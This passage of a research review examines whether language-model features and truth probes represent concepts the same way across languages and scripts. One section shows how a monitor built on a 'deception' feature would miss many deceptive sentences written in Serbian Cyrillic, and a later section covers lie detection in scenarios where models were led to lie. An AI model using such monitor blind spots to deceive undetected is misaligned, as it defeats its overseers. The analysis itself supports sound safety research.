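The 34.6 per cent miss rate includes Serbian sentences that do not contain the labelled concept, so it does not measure how often features miss relevant text. Karne checked 60 of the misses by hand and found the concept at least partly present in only 58 per cent of them, and clearly present in 42 per cent. For example, a feature labelled "emergency preparedness" was active on the English and Russian versions of a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands, but not on the Serbian Cyrillic version. This is a failure of invariance, but if the label is right, the mistake was the feature's activation in English and Russian.

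In 92 per cent of the 60 cases, the label at least partly described the texts on which the feature was most active. A label based on those texts can evidently be accurate and still describe the feature's ordinary activity badly, which was the complaint about the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Karne was the only annotator for the hand check, which covered only misses. Calculating a corrected miss rate would also require knowing how often the concept was present in the sentences that the features did respond to.

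In *Disentangling concept semantics via multilingual averaging in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Reilly, Jiménez-Ruiz and Weyde (2025) described concepts such as "author" in short texts, translated the texts, and kept only the features active in both languages. The correlation between the similarity of two concepts' features and the links experts had drawn between concepts rose from 0.09 for English alone to 0.39 for English and French. With longer descriptions, adding French raised it only from 0.18 to 0.20. The features kept for "author" had labels about such things as the token "N". Either the labels were wrong, or features can jointly carry a concept that none of them represents individually.

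#### Monitoring a "deception" feature

Karne uses a feature for deception to explain the risk, but did not test one. Suppose a company raises an alarm whenever such a feature is active in its model, and the feature behaves like the average one at layer 53. The alarm would miss about 70 of 1,000 deceptive sentences when they are reworded in English, and about 350 when they are written in Serbian Cyrillic. The company would also see fewer alarms per message in Serbian and, with nothing in the feature's label to indicate the missed cases, might conclude that its model is more honest in that language.

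Lowering the alarm's threshold would not recover these sentences, because the SAEs in this study set a feature to exactly zero unless its raw value exceeds a cut-off learned in training. A feature that reaches 90% of its cut-off in Serbian is therefore zero, the same as one that does not respond at all. A probe trained directly on the activations might detect the weaker signal if its training examples included Serbian.

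A real monitor would probably do better than this. Karne read the features only at the last token, usually a full stop, where the model is predicting what comes next. One feature labelled "Olympic athletes" was inactive at the end of a Serbian Cyrillic sentence about a Polish skier, but it may well have been active at the word for "skier". A monitor that reads every token is more likely to catch the concept, but also more likely to raise a false alarm. Karne also notes that a more general feature may activate in place of a specific one. If a feature for dishonesty is active where the one for deception is not, the model still represents the content, and a company that monitors a group of related features would detect it.

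Anyone relying on a feature in a particular language and script should first measure its miss rate there, using texts that clearly contain the concept. Karne also proposes that automatic labellers read examples in several languages, and that directories flag features that respond inconsistently to equivalent texts. Either would be less trouble than discovering after deployment that a feature misses the concept in some languages or scripts.

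### Why romanized text gives a different answer

Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, seem to contradict the Serbian results. They used software to rewrite Hindi, Russian, Japanese and several other languages in Latin letters, then compared the model's responses to the native and romanized text. The overlap between the two was usually below 0.3, and the overlap between romanized text and English was close to zero. They conclude that models process different scripts in largely separate internal spaces.

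The results differ mainly because the studies counted different things. Karne lists every feature that is active on one sentence. Verma and colleagues first search a collection of sentences for units associated with a language, meaning units that are much more active in one or a few languages than in the others, and then compare these units across scripts. To qualify, an SAE feature also had to be active in at least 98 per cent of the sentences in at least one language. A feature for deception or skiing could not pass that filter, because most sentences are about something else. The features that remain mark a text as Hindi or Russian, for example, so it isn't surprising that many of them depend on the script.

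Both results could come from the same model. Suppose a sentence activates 22 features in each of two scripts: the same 19 respond to content, and 3 others respond to the particular script. The overlap is then 19/25, or 0.76, across all active features, and zero across the script-specific ones.

Verma and colleagues also found that overlap was about 0.6 when they shuffled the words in each sentence, much higher than after romanization, which supports this reading. Shuffling can turn "the dog bit the man" into "the man bit the dog", so units that hardly react to it are not tracking the sentence's meaning, and their invariance is evidence against their representing a concept.

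The texts also differ. Serbian speakers write in both alphabets, whereas Japanese romanized by software rarely appears in a model's training data. Karne gives this as the reason for the disagreement. Verma and colleagues reply to the general worry that larger models can translate romanized text. Their reply is convincing for Russian. On a scale that measures similarity of meaning, Llama-3-8B scored 0.67 when translating romanized Russian into English and 0.75 when translating from Cyrillic, yet the average overlap between native and romanized units in that model was only about 0.25. For Japanese the scores were 0.14 and 0.67, so the model mostly failed to translate the romanized text, and low overlap is to be expected.

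They also used smaller models (1 to 9 billion weights) and read activations from inside the layers' processing blocks, while Karne read the running total passed from one layer to the next. The published figures don't show how much each difference contributes. Applying Karne's measure to romanized Russian, or Verma's to Serbian, would resolve most of this uncertainty.

### From shared features to used features

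The evidence so far concerns which features are active, but overlap in active features is a poor guide to whether the model uses them, which is the subject of premise 5. In an experiment reported on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They found 27 features in the parts of the computation that looked shared. Of these, 20 were active for all three prompts, but only 10 influenced the answer enough to stay in the simplified diagram of the computation for all three.

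Verma and colleagues intervened on individual units of the model instead of SAE features, but the result is hard to interpret. They replaced the activity of selected units during Hindi text with the same units' average activity on English. Doing this to units specific to native-script Hindi multiplied Llama-3-8B's perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts a text) by 7.7, while doing it to units shared between native and romanized Hindi raised perplexity by only 6 per cent. The smaller effect could occur even if the shared units are important. If they really are independent of language, their average activity on English should be close to their usual activity on Hindi, so the replacement would change little.

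There is clearer evidence that models can change script and content separately. In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) took Hindi and Arabic sentences, each written in both its native script and Latin letters, and computed the average difference in activations between the two scripts. Adding this difference at every layer while Llama-3.1-8B was writing made it switch script. When asked in Devanagari, the usual Hindi script, how to manage time better, it gave its tips in Hindi but in Latin letters. This is equivariance of the kind described earlier, and it explains how a simple probe can tell the two scripts apart almost perfectly in the later layers while many features stay the same.

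Gurgurov and colleagues changed the script, however, and left open which features carry the content that stayed the same. In the March study, Karne points out that no one has yet tested whether switching off or transplanting the shared features for Serbian affects the model's ability to understand both scripts. Anthropic ran a similar experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, inserting features from an English prompt into the model's processing of French and Chinese prompts.

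## Shared meaning or hidden English

The features that Anthropic's researchers took from an English prompt also worked in French and Chinese. This could mean that Claude represents content in a form that belongs to no particular language, or that it converts French and Chinese into English early on and then works in English, so the English features still apply. Researchers call a language used this way inside a model a pivot language.

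An English pivot would weaken premise 4, because translating a text rules out English keywords only if the model does not translate it back. In the earlier worked example, a keyword detector had a 0.1 chance of being active on the translation. With an English pivot, that chance might be 0.9, the same as for a concept detector, so the translation would no longer help to tell them apart. After both tests, the probability of the concept hypothesis would be 0.57 instead of 0.84, and the probability of the keyword hypothesis would be 0.36. Testing more languages would not help, because the model would turn them all into much the same English.

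### What each hypothesis predicts

Under both hypotheses, a model's early layers convert text into a common form, its middle layers work on that form, and its last layers produce words in the output language. The hypotheses differ on whether the common form is a state for the content, which English, French and Chinese texts can all produce, or the state the model would have for the equivalent English words. Several popular tests cannot distinguish these possibilities.

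| Observation | If concepts are shared | If English is the pivot |
|---|---|---|
| Translations activate the same middle-layer features | Expected | Expected |
| Features from an English prompt work in other languages | Expected | Expected |
| Middle layers can be read as English words | Possible, if the shared states lie close to English | Expected |
| Distinctions that English lacks survive between two other languages | Expected | Often lost |
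| Languages still share features when English does not dominate the training data | Expected | Less likely |
| Learning another language changes the model's English concepts | Likely | No particular reason to expect it |

English uses "know" for both facts and people, while French has *savoir* and *connaître* and German has *wissen* and *kennen*. When translating from French to German, a model that first converted the French verb into "know" would have to guess the German verb from the rest of the sentence, while a model with shared concepts could keep the distinction.

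Even a nearly perfect score across languages can leave open whether a model uses shared meaning or hidden English. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) built directions for 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts, including some about honesty and deception, from synthetic stories in five languages. The stories were written in pairs that shared a setup and differed in which concept they showed. The researchers left one language out, built the directions from the other four and used them to sort stories in the missing language. The median AUC was between 0.997 and 0.999, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Because the stories were matched, this is good evidence that the directions discriminate between the opposed concepts. But a model with an English pivot would do just as well, since stories in all five languages would reach its middle layers as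 English.

### The opposite of "small"

The prompts in Anthropic's experiment were 'The opposite of "small" is', followed by an opening quotation mark, and the equivalents in French and Chinese. To see how Claude 3.5 Haiku arrived at a word for "large", the researchers drew an attribution graph for each prompt, which is a diagram of the features that contributed to the answer and their effects on one another. The graphs had much the same parts in each language:

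- The operand: early features that respond to smallness at the word "small", *petit* or 小.
- The operation: middle-layer features that become active when the next word should be an opposite.
- The language: features that register which language the text is in, from cues such as a quotation mark opening in French text.

The antonym features lead from smallness to features that promote words for "large", and the language features help determine which of those words Claude writes. If this description is right, replacing one part should leave the others working. The researchers tried it with each part:

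1. They suppressed the antonym features and inserted synonym features from the English prompt 'A synonym of "small" is'. Claude gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt.
2. At the word for "small", they replaced the features for size with features for heat, taken from an English prompt about "hot". Claude gave an opposite of "hot", again in the right language.
3. They replaced the features that register the language with those for another language. Claude answered the same question in the new language.

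These results are strong evidence for premise 5, because each change altered the answer as the feature's description predicted. They also show discrimination, since replacing size with heat produced a different answer.

However, the synonym features needed about six times their strength in the original synonym prompt, and the answer began to change at about four times, in all three languages. The features the researchers identified are therefore probably only part of what Claude uses. Their method could not detect another part, because the antonym features work partly by changing which earlier words the model attends to. The languages also share less than the diagram suggests, since only 10 of the 27 features mentioned earlier remained in all three simplified graphs.

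The swaps alone do little to rule out an English pivot. Synonym features from English would also work in a model that translated *petit* into "small", found "large" and translated that into *grand*. Replacing that model's language features would change only the final translation.

The connections to the output are more informative. The features that promote "large" respond in many languages, but they have stronger direct effects on the English words "large" and "big" than on their equivalents in other languages. Those languages depend more on features that promote a particular word in a particular language. In English, the quotation-mark features work largely by suppressing features that would otherwise suppress the English word. The researchers concluded that Claude uses "genuinely multilingual features", with English as its default output. A default is a weaker role than a pivot, because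 it affects how Claude puts an answer into words but not necessarily how Claude finds the answer.

### Grammar that English does not have

Grammar is a harder case for the pivot hypothesis. The French noun *table* is feminine, but the English noun has no gender, so a model that kept only the English word would lose that information.

In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) looked for features that represent gender, number, tense and other grammatical properties. They studied Llama-3-8B, whose training data is over 90 per cent English, and Aya-23-8B, which was built for 23 languages. For each property and language, they trained a probe on activations from the middle of the model and listed the 32 SAE features that most influenced the probe. Up to half of the listed features were the same across languages. One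 feature was on the gender list for all 15 languages in the study that mark gender.

Brinkmann and colleagues then removed every feature that appeared on the lists of at least two languages. In Llama 3, the probes' average accuracy fell to 61 per cent, which is near chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features lowered it to 64 per cent, so a small number of features carried most of the information. Some fall was inevitable because they had chosen the features for their influence on the probes, but the result still shows that the probes depended heavily on features shared between languages, even in a model trained mostly on English.

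This experiment measures the accuracy of probes, not what the model writes, so it does not establish premise 5. Brinkmann and colleagues therefore changed one feature at a time while Llama 3 translated between English, French, German and Turkish. They could often change a property of the translation, such as present to past or singular to plural, usually without affecting the other properties they measured. But for some properties, a single feature was often not enough. The interventions also needed feature values outside the normal range, tuned for each property and language, and sometimes produced nonsense. Some features that strongly influenced a probe seemed to have no comparable effect on the model's writing.

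Brinkmann and colleagues conclude that the common language inside such models may consist of concepts, probably biased towards English, rather than English words. This seems right for grammar. A defender of the pivot hypothesis could reply that a model might convert the French noun *table* into the English noun and represent its gender in a separate feature. The experiments do not rule out this possibility, because they did not test the meanings of nouns and verbs.

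### How the dispute over English began

The pivot hypothesis owes much of its prominence to *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024), in which Wendler and colleagues studied Llama 2, a family of models trained mainly on English. They used a technique called the logit lens, which takes an activation from an intermediate layer and applies the step that normally turns the final activation into predictions:

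$$\mathbf{p}_\ell = \text{softmax}\big(W\,\text{norm}(\mathbf{h}_\ell)\big)$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_\ell$ is the activation at layer $\ell$, "norm" rescales it, $W$ gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is roughly what the model would predict as the next token if it stopped at that layer.

One prompt asked for a translation of the French *fleur* ("flower") into Chinese. In the first half of the layers, the lens showed no suitable word. Then the English "flower" suddenly became likely, and the Chinese 花 replaced it only near the last layer. This pattern is consistent with translation through English, but it could also arise without it, because the lens has to express every activation as tokens. If a model had a state for flowers that belonged to no language, the lens would still show the token that best matched it, which could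 easily be "flower" in a model trained mainly on English. According to Brinkmann and colleagues, Wendler and colleagues found a space of concepts that lies closer to English than to other languages, which falls between the two explanations.

Schut, Gal and Farquhar argued in 2025 that models favour English more strongly. The blog post *do language models think in english* describes how they combined three techniques, including an example where they applied the lens to a French sentence about a boat sailing smoothly. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) reports that they also found evidence beyond the lens, as inserting English representations can improve a model's performance. This suggests that English serves as an intermediate form, but the result would also make sense if English activations were the clearest examples of a shared state, since the model has had the most practice with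 English.

Dumas and colleagues found evidence for shared meaning using activation patching, in which a researcher copies an activation from one prompt into the processing of another. They transferred a concept such as "car" from one language to another. *Separating Syntax from Language* takes this as evidence that models encode language and content separately and determine the language in earlier layers. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) instead interprets the patching evidence as support for concepts that are independent of language but still aligned with English.

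These readings are closer than they sound, and some of the remaining disagreement comes from imprecise citation. *LinguaMap* (2026) cites Wendler, Schut and Anthropic's researchers together as evidence of "English-thinking", and describes English as the default internal representation, whereas Anthropic's researchers had called English the default output of a multilingual representation.

#### The default language depends on training

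Recent work with the lens fits the idea of a default output. *Language Defaults Before Content* measured which kinds of token became likely as a model translated from English. When the target was Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian, the probability of common English function words rose from 0.012 at layer 16 to 0.47 at layer 22, then fell to 0.03 by layer 33. When the target was Russian, the probability of Cyrillic letters was at most 0.10 up to layer 23 and reached 0.97 by layer 33. Patching experiments pointed to the same layers. The paper concludes that the model first defaults to English and other well-resourced languages in Latin script, and only later switches to the target language. However, the source text was in English, which may explain some of the English in the middle layers.

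In other models, the default language is not English. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) applied the lens to Qwen-3, a Chinese model, and found many Chinese tokens. In a model that reasons in Japanese, it found mostly Japanese tokens. It warns that this evidence is suggestive and does not establish causes. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) notes that earlier studies also found different pivots in models whose training did not centre on English, and asks whether different probes give the same result on the same activations. If the apparent pivot depends on the training data, English has no special status. But these results do not show whether a model translates into its main language or has shared states that lie close to it.

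#### Translation in plain view

Some models also translate into English openly. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) studied agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks. When given a task in another language, the agents often translated it into English, planned in English and then answered. The experiment removed the translation tool from four models to test whether they still made the same choices in different languages.

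When the comparison controlled for length, removing the tool lowered agreement between languages in proportion to how much a model had relied on English. Without that control, removing it seemed to make all four models more consistent. The drop in agreement held on each benchmark for the three models that translated heavily, but not for the one that translated least. When told to reason in the language of the task, the models complied less than 1 per cent of the time.

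These agents visibly translate into English as they work, which explains part of the invariance in their behaviour. A tester who saw only their final actions could easily have attributed the agreement to shared concepts. But these visible translations are no evidence that a model also translates into English within its layers.

### Changing how much English a model learns

A more direct test is to vary the share of English in a model's training data. Using the multilingual scores described earlier, Harrasse and colleagues found shared features in the middle layers of their 12-layer models whether English made up 90 per cent of the training text or 20 per cent, the same share as each of the other four languages. The languages in the balanced model shared features even though English had no advantage that would make it the natural pivot.

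They also drew attribution graphs for simple sentences, such as one that begins with a list of the seasons. The graphs had language-specific features at the start and end and dense groups of multilingual features in between. Some graphs from the model trained on 90 per cent English lacked the late group of English features, so the model did not always rely on English even though English dominated its training data. In a separate comparison, they found no systematic bias towards English representations. Features for words such as "the" were still largely specific to one language, as Schut and colleagues had observed.

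Harrasse and colleagues could also change the output language by setting the late features for one language to zero and adding those for another, taken from translated prompts. The right word in the new language then ranked much higher among the model's predictions, though making it the top prediction usually took further adjustments.

The paper's wording has caused some confusion. The original version reported "strong evidence for pivot language representations", meaning a form shared by all the languages, but the paper argued against the view that models think in English. A version from February 2026 refers to shared representations instead, which describes the result better and makes the paper harder to cite in support of that view.

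The experiment is good evidence that sharing between languages does not require English to dominate the training data. It doesn't show that large commercial models have no English pivot, because the models tested had only about 178 million weights and could have developed a different solution. A model might form shared concepts when its training languages are balanced and take a shortcut through English when English dominates. The result with 90 per cent English makes this less likely, but a few attribution graphs from small models cannot rule it out.

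Differences between existing models also suggest that training affects how much they share across languages. In *Beyond Linear Concepts*, Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026) grouped activations into clusters instead of looking for directions, then used parallel English and Mandarin sentences to see which clusters responded to both languages. Sharing was strongest in Qwen, weaker in Llama and absent in GPT-2, the English-only comparison. The GPT-2 result is a useful check, because a measure that found shared concepts there would be unreliable.

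#### Sharing that grows during training

Shared states also take time to develop. Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, examined copies of the multilingual model BLOOM saved at different points in its training. They scored how well each neuron (a single unit inside the model) distinguished sentences about a concept, such as "house" or "earthquake", from other sentences, and did this for 200 concepts in each language. The scores agreed weakly between languages after 1,000 training steps and much more strongly after 400,000.

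They suggest that the model begins with separate states for "house", *casa* and *Haus*, and merges them because it has limited room to store them. If so, separate storage is a plausible rival explanation for models early in training, but less so later. The merging was incomplete, since agreement stayed higher among languages in Latin script than between those languages and ones in other scripts.

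Riemenschneider and Frank then activated neurons that they had found using only Spanish sentences. The model wrote coherent text about the concept, but in English, so the neurons evidently did not just produce Spanish vocabulary. However, like the Anthropic experiment, this result has two possible explanations. The neurons may represent a concept shared across languages, with English as the default output, or they may represent the English word and also respond to Spanish sentences.

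### Models that never met

Using separately trained models can rule out a pivot altogether. Zada, Nastase and colleagues (2025), in *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space*, used three versions of BERT, an older language model that learns by filling in missing words. One was trained only on English, one only on Chinese and one only on French. The researchers gave each model *The Little Prince* in its own language and averaged its activations over each of about 1,650 sentences.

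The activations of separate models have no common coordinates, so they can't be compared directly. Zada and colleagues used half of the sentences to find a rotation that aligned one model's activations with another's, then tested it on the other half. After accounting for the similarity between untrained models, the average correlation rose from 0.054 in the first layer to 0.154 in the later middle layers, then fell to 0.116 in the last layer. English and French matched each other better than either matched Chinese.

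These correlations are small, but an English pivot cannot explain why a model trained only on Chinese resembles one trained only on French. The comparison with untrained models also makes it unlikely that sentence length and similar cues explain all of the resemblance. Topic is harder to rule out, because a sentence about the prince's flower differs from one about a king in any language, and a rotation could align those broad differences without matching finer concepts.

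*The Same but Different* compared the internal circuits that handle grammar in models trained on English, Chinese, or both. It found evidence that the models use the same circuit where the two languages use the same grammatical process.

*A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) proposes an explanation for this kind of convergence, in which sentences are the product of rules at several levels. Languages share the upper, more abstract levels but differ in the lower ones, which determine vocabulary and local word order. Learning to predict text in any language should therefore lead a model to recover the shared levels. The paper also notes that the resemblance strengthens with better training and greater capacity and is weaker for low-resource languages. On this account, a shared state requires enough text, but not English or any contact between the languages.

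### When another language changes the English

If a model simply translated other languages into English, there would be no particular reason to expect its English concepts to change when it learned Chinese. *Double Trouble* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, August 2026) tested this with 40 small models of identical design. Some learned only English, while the others also learned Chinese, French, Persian, Dutch, Ukrainian, Bulgarian, Indonesian or German.

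For each pair of models, they used 3,000 common English words to rotate one model's activations into line with the other's. They then located 1,000 different English concepts along 50 contrasts, such as white against red or individualism against collectivism. For one contrast, the disagreement between models $a$ and $b$ is

$$D = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{w\in C}\big|\,\mathbf{x}^a_w\cdot\mathbf{u}^a-\mathbf{x}^b_w\cdot\mathbf{u}^b\,\big|$$

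where $C$ is the set of concepts, $\mathbf{x}_w$ is a model's aligned activation for concept $w$, and $\mathbf{u}$ is the direction from one end of the contrast to the other. Two English-only models also disagree somewhat if they start from different random weights, so Mukherjee and colleagues subtracted that amount. A result of 0 therefore means that learning another language made no difference beyond chance variation in training.

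They compared each of the eight languages with English in four ways, and all 32 results were above 0. The median was 0.18 in the strictest control for English data, where both models received the same amount of English from separate sets of documents. When the models instead had the same total training, the median was 0.53 with shared English documents and 0.32 with separate ones. On average, the differences were largest in the middle layers, where other studies find the most sharing between languages.

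This is evidence against a fixed English core to which the model attaches other languages. It also complicates the idea of a neutral shared concept, since the model's representation of an English phrase depends on which other languages it learned. But on another measure, which compared each concept's 25 nearest neighbours, the disagreement exceeded chance variation by only 0.015. Concepts seem to have moved along particular contrasts while mostly keeping the same neighbours.

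Mukherjee and colleagues also found that the same concept could shift in opposite directions depending on which language was paired with English. They trained only one model per condition for each bilingual mixture, so some of these shifts may be due to chance. Their cause is also uncertain. Chinese texts may associate ideas differently from English ones, or Chinese may compete with English for limited space in the model. Training on an invented language with exactly the same associations as English would help separate these explanations. The study did not examine whether the shifts affect what the models write.

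### Similar features that cannot be exchanged

If a feature represents the same thing in French and English, replacing its English value with its French value should do little harm. This is a stricter requirement than a high overlap score. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (Bogdanov and Huang, 2026) tested whether making features more similar also makes them easier to exchange.

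Five small models solved school mathematics problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. Bogdanov and Huang kept only the problems that a model solved in all six languages, which left between 60 and 202 per model. They then trained two SAEs on each chosen layer. One was ordinary. The other, which they call a GI-SAE, also minimised the average of

$$-\log\frac{\sum_{j\in P_i}e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k\ne i}e^{s_{ik}}}$$

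Here $s_{ij}$ is the scaled similarity between the features for activations $i$ and $j$, and $P_i$ contains the other activations from the same problem, in any language. The term is small when features for the same problem resemble each other more than they resemble features for other problems. It changes only the SAE, not the language model.

The exchange had four steps:

1. Record the features at matching positions in two solutions to the same problem, for example one in English and one in French.
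2. Find the features that are active in both.
3. Replace their English values with the French ones, and leave everything else as it was.
4. Continue running the model and measure how much its prediction of the next token changes.

The score is the KL divergence caused by the exchange, minus the divergence in a same-language comparison, divided by the number of features exchanged. A lower score means the features are more interchangeable.

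| Model | Shared features, ordinary SAE | Shared features, GI-SAE | Layers where exchange became less disruptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11–62% | 16–67% | 11 of 11 |
| Qwen3-4B | 13–51% | 24–69% | 14 of 14 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4–6% | 1–17% | 7 of 17 |
| Phi-3-mini | 1–17% | 9–39% | 7 of 20 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87–96% | 85–94% | 0 of 16 |

A measure of overall geometric similarity between languages rose at nearly every layer in all five models, but exchange became less disruptive at only 39 of the 78 layers. For example, at layer 17 of Llama, the GI-SAE raised the share of common features from 6.1 to 9.2 per cent, but the disruption per feature more than tripled. The models themselves did not change, so a higher similarity score can come from a change in how the researchers describe the activations.

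The gap can exist without this extra training, as it does in Gemma. In the ordinary SAE at layer 15, 96.5 per cent of active features were shared between languages, yet exchanging their values changed the most likely next token 63 per cent of the time. Some of these changes may be harmless. When almost every feature is active in both languages, their values must carry much of the information about the text's language. French values would then push the next word towards French, which is equivariance rather than a failure to share meaning.

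A more worrying result comes from a control experiment at one Gemma layer, where Bogdanov and Huang inserted values from a different mathematics problem instead of a translation of the same one. This was slightly less disruptive than using the translation, with a score of 0.0081 against 0.0088. Gemma shares about 90 per cent of its features even between different problems, so its high overlap between translations is little evidence that it represents the same problem in two languages. In the other models, exchanging features between translations was usually less disruptive than the control, as it was in 25 of 28 comparisons overall.

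Bogdanov and Huang also looked at what the most widely shared features respond to. Some were active on the punctuation just before an answer, others on the verb that introduces it or on markers of a new step in the reasoning. Most of the strongest ones appeared near the end of a solution, not in the middle of the calculation. These features are useful to a model in any language, and they may well represent something like "the answer comes next". They are much weaker evidence that the model uses the same concepts to do the arithmetic in all six languages.

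## Truth representations that fail under rewording

Failing an invariance test can be as ambiguous as passing one, and the most closely studied failures concern truth. Researchers have trained many probes to separate true statements from false ones using a model's activations. These probes often stop working when someone adds "not" to the statements, misspells a few words or translates them. The model may no longer represent whether the altered statements are true, which would mean that its concept of truth depends on wording. Or the probe may have been detecting something other than truth from the start.

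### Early truth probes

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell compiled 6,084 statements on six subjects, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" (true) and "The hyena has a freshwater habitat" (false). They trained probes, which were small neural networks, to classify statements as true or false from a model's activations. They trained the probes on five subjects and tested them on the sixth, so a probe could not succeed just by learning about cities or animals. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated the experiment on a larger model, LLaMA 30B, and added statements about capitals. Their probes classified between 69 and 97 per cent of statements correctly, depending on the subject and the layer.

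Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported later in 2023 that a linear probe is enough to tell true statements from false ones, because the two separate along a direction in the activations. A probe trained on one set of statements often works on others. The words alone could conceivably reveal the answer, so *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares their probes with a classifier that receives only the words. Both learned from statements comparing numbers ("larger than" and "smaller than") and then judged translations from Spanish into English. The word classifier was right 49 per cent of the time, while Marks and Tegmark's probes were right 97 per cent of the time, both for a model with 13 billion weights and for one with 70 billion. Something in the activations therefore correlates with truth in two very different subjects.

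The probes did much worse when trained only on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" ones. Their accuracy was 7 per cent for the smaller model and 55 per cent for the larger one, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The word classifier got every statement wrong, probably because the pairs of numbers that make "larger than" true make "smaller than" false. The smaller model's probe made nearly the same mistakes, so it did little better on this task than memorising number pairs would.

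### The word "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann made near-miss controls by adding "not" to statements about science and companies. Their probes correctly classified 81 to 83 per cent of the affirmative science statements, but only 37 to 41 per cent of the negated ones. They then added the affirmative science statements and 550 negated company statements to the training data, which raised accuracy on the negated science statements to between 53 and 60 per cent.

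A probe with no information about negated statements would score 50 per cent, so a probe that scores 37 has some information but often labels them the wrong way round. Levinstein and Herrmann suggest that it detects a property that coincides with truth in the training data, such as being true and containing no negation. They also list properties that are harder to remove, including being commonly believed and being easy to verify online. A translation test would not expose a probe for common belief, because translating a statement hardly changes how many people believe it.

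Training a probe without labels did not help. In contrast-consistent search, a method from Collin Burns and colleagues, the probe gives a probability to a statement $x^+$ and to its negation $x^-$, and training minimises

$$\big(1-p(x^+)-p(x^-)\big)^2+\min\{p(x^+),\,p(x^-)\}^2$$

The left-hand term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the right-hand term is small when one of them is near 0. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes did very well on this objective but were right only 50 to 57 per cent of the time. At the last layer, they gave affirmative statements an average probability of 0.968 and negated ones 0.035. They had mostly learned to detect "not", which satisfies the objective perfectly.

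Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal* (2024), replied that models do represent truth in general, but that a probe trained only on affirmative statements mixes it with something else. On their account, the activation on a statement is roughly

$$\mathbf{x}\approx\mathbf{m}+t\,\mathbf{g}+t\,n\,\mathbf{q}$$

Here $\mathbf{m}$ is an average activation, $t$ is $+1$ for a true statement and $-1$ for a false one, and $n$ is $+1$ for an affirmative statement and $-1$ for a negated one. The direction $\mathbf{g}$ marks truth in both kinds of statement. The direction $\mathbf{q}$ marks truth in affirmative statements but falsehood in negated ones. A probe that has only affirmative statements to learn from cannot tell the two directions apart, so suppose that it learns their sum. Its reading on a negated statement, measured from the average, is then

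$$t\,(\mathbf{g}+\mathbf{q})\cdot(\mathbf{g}-\mathbf{q})=t\,\big(\|\mathbf{g}\|^2-\|\mathbf{q}\|^2\big)$$

The probe works on negated statements if $\mathbf{g}$ is longer than $\mathbf{q}$, does no better than guessing if they are equally long, and gives reversed answers if $\mathbf{q}$ is longer.

Training on both kinds of statement separates the two directions. Bürger and colleagues' classifier correctly classified 94 per cent of simple statements and detected 95 per cent of lies in scenarios where earlier text had led the model to lie, compared with 79 per cent for an ordinary linear probe. In an online discussion of *Truth is Universal*, a reader asked whether $\mathbf{g}$ might be a mixture that flips with some other property, such as whether the statement is in French. Bürger conceded that this was possible, since nobody can test every change, but pointed out that the direction had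 worked on new topics, new types of statement and the lying scenarios.

The balance between the two directions also depends on the layer, and so does whether a probe passes the negation test. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of four models, using statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", and tested them on negated versions. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUC near 0 on the negated statements, so they ranked nearly every false one above the true ones. Probes from the middle layers onward worked well. At layer 7, $\mathbf{q}$ accounted for about 38 per cent of the variation related to truth and $\mathbf{g}$ for about 10 per cent. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about 33 per cent, and in later layers $\mathbf{g}$ accounted for more than $\mathbf{q}$.

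Levinstein and Herrmann's probes, however, had failed in the last layers of their model. This could be because their model was older or because their probes were non-linear.

Models seem to handle negation itself quite well. In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026), probes on middle layers of models with 1 to 12 billion weights told negated sentences from affirmative ones perfectly, and for most pairs of languages a probe trained in one worked in the other. An intervention on negation also flipped the output for 30 of 44 Chinese examples that expressed negation with a prefix or an antonym, which a detector for one word would not explain.

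### Retraining the probe on altered text

A probe trained on ordinary statements can fail on altered ones even if the model still separates true from false, because the model may now separate them along a different direction. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, therefore trained new probes on each altered version of their data. If a probe trained on misspelled statements also fails to tell true misspelled statements from false ones, the original probe is less likely to be the cause of the failure.

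They tested ten models with between 1 and 70 billion weights, from the Llama, Gemma, OLMo and OLMo-2 families. One dataset was True-False, Azaria and Mitchell's statements. The other three paired questions with candidate answers: MMLU, which covers school and professional subjects; OpenBookQA, which calls for some reasoning; and TruthfulQA, which is about common misconceptions. They altered the text in five ways:

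- one to five random typos
- stray punctuation every 5 to 25 characters
- unusual word order, in the style of Yoda from *Star Wars*
- negation
- machine translation into French and Spanish

They measured truth in three ways. Two were probes on the model's activations, one linear and one a small neural network. The third, called P(True), uses the model's output. After six worked examples, the model chooses whether a statement is correct or incorrect, and the score is the probability it gives to "correct" divided by the total probability it gives to "correct" and "incorrect".

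To place the alterations on one scale, Haller and colleagues used perplexity. For a text with tokens $u_1,\dots,u_N$ it is

$$\text{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(u_i\mid u_1,\dots,u_{i-1})\Big)$$

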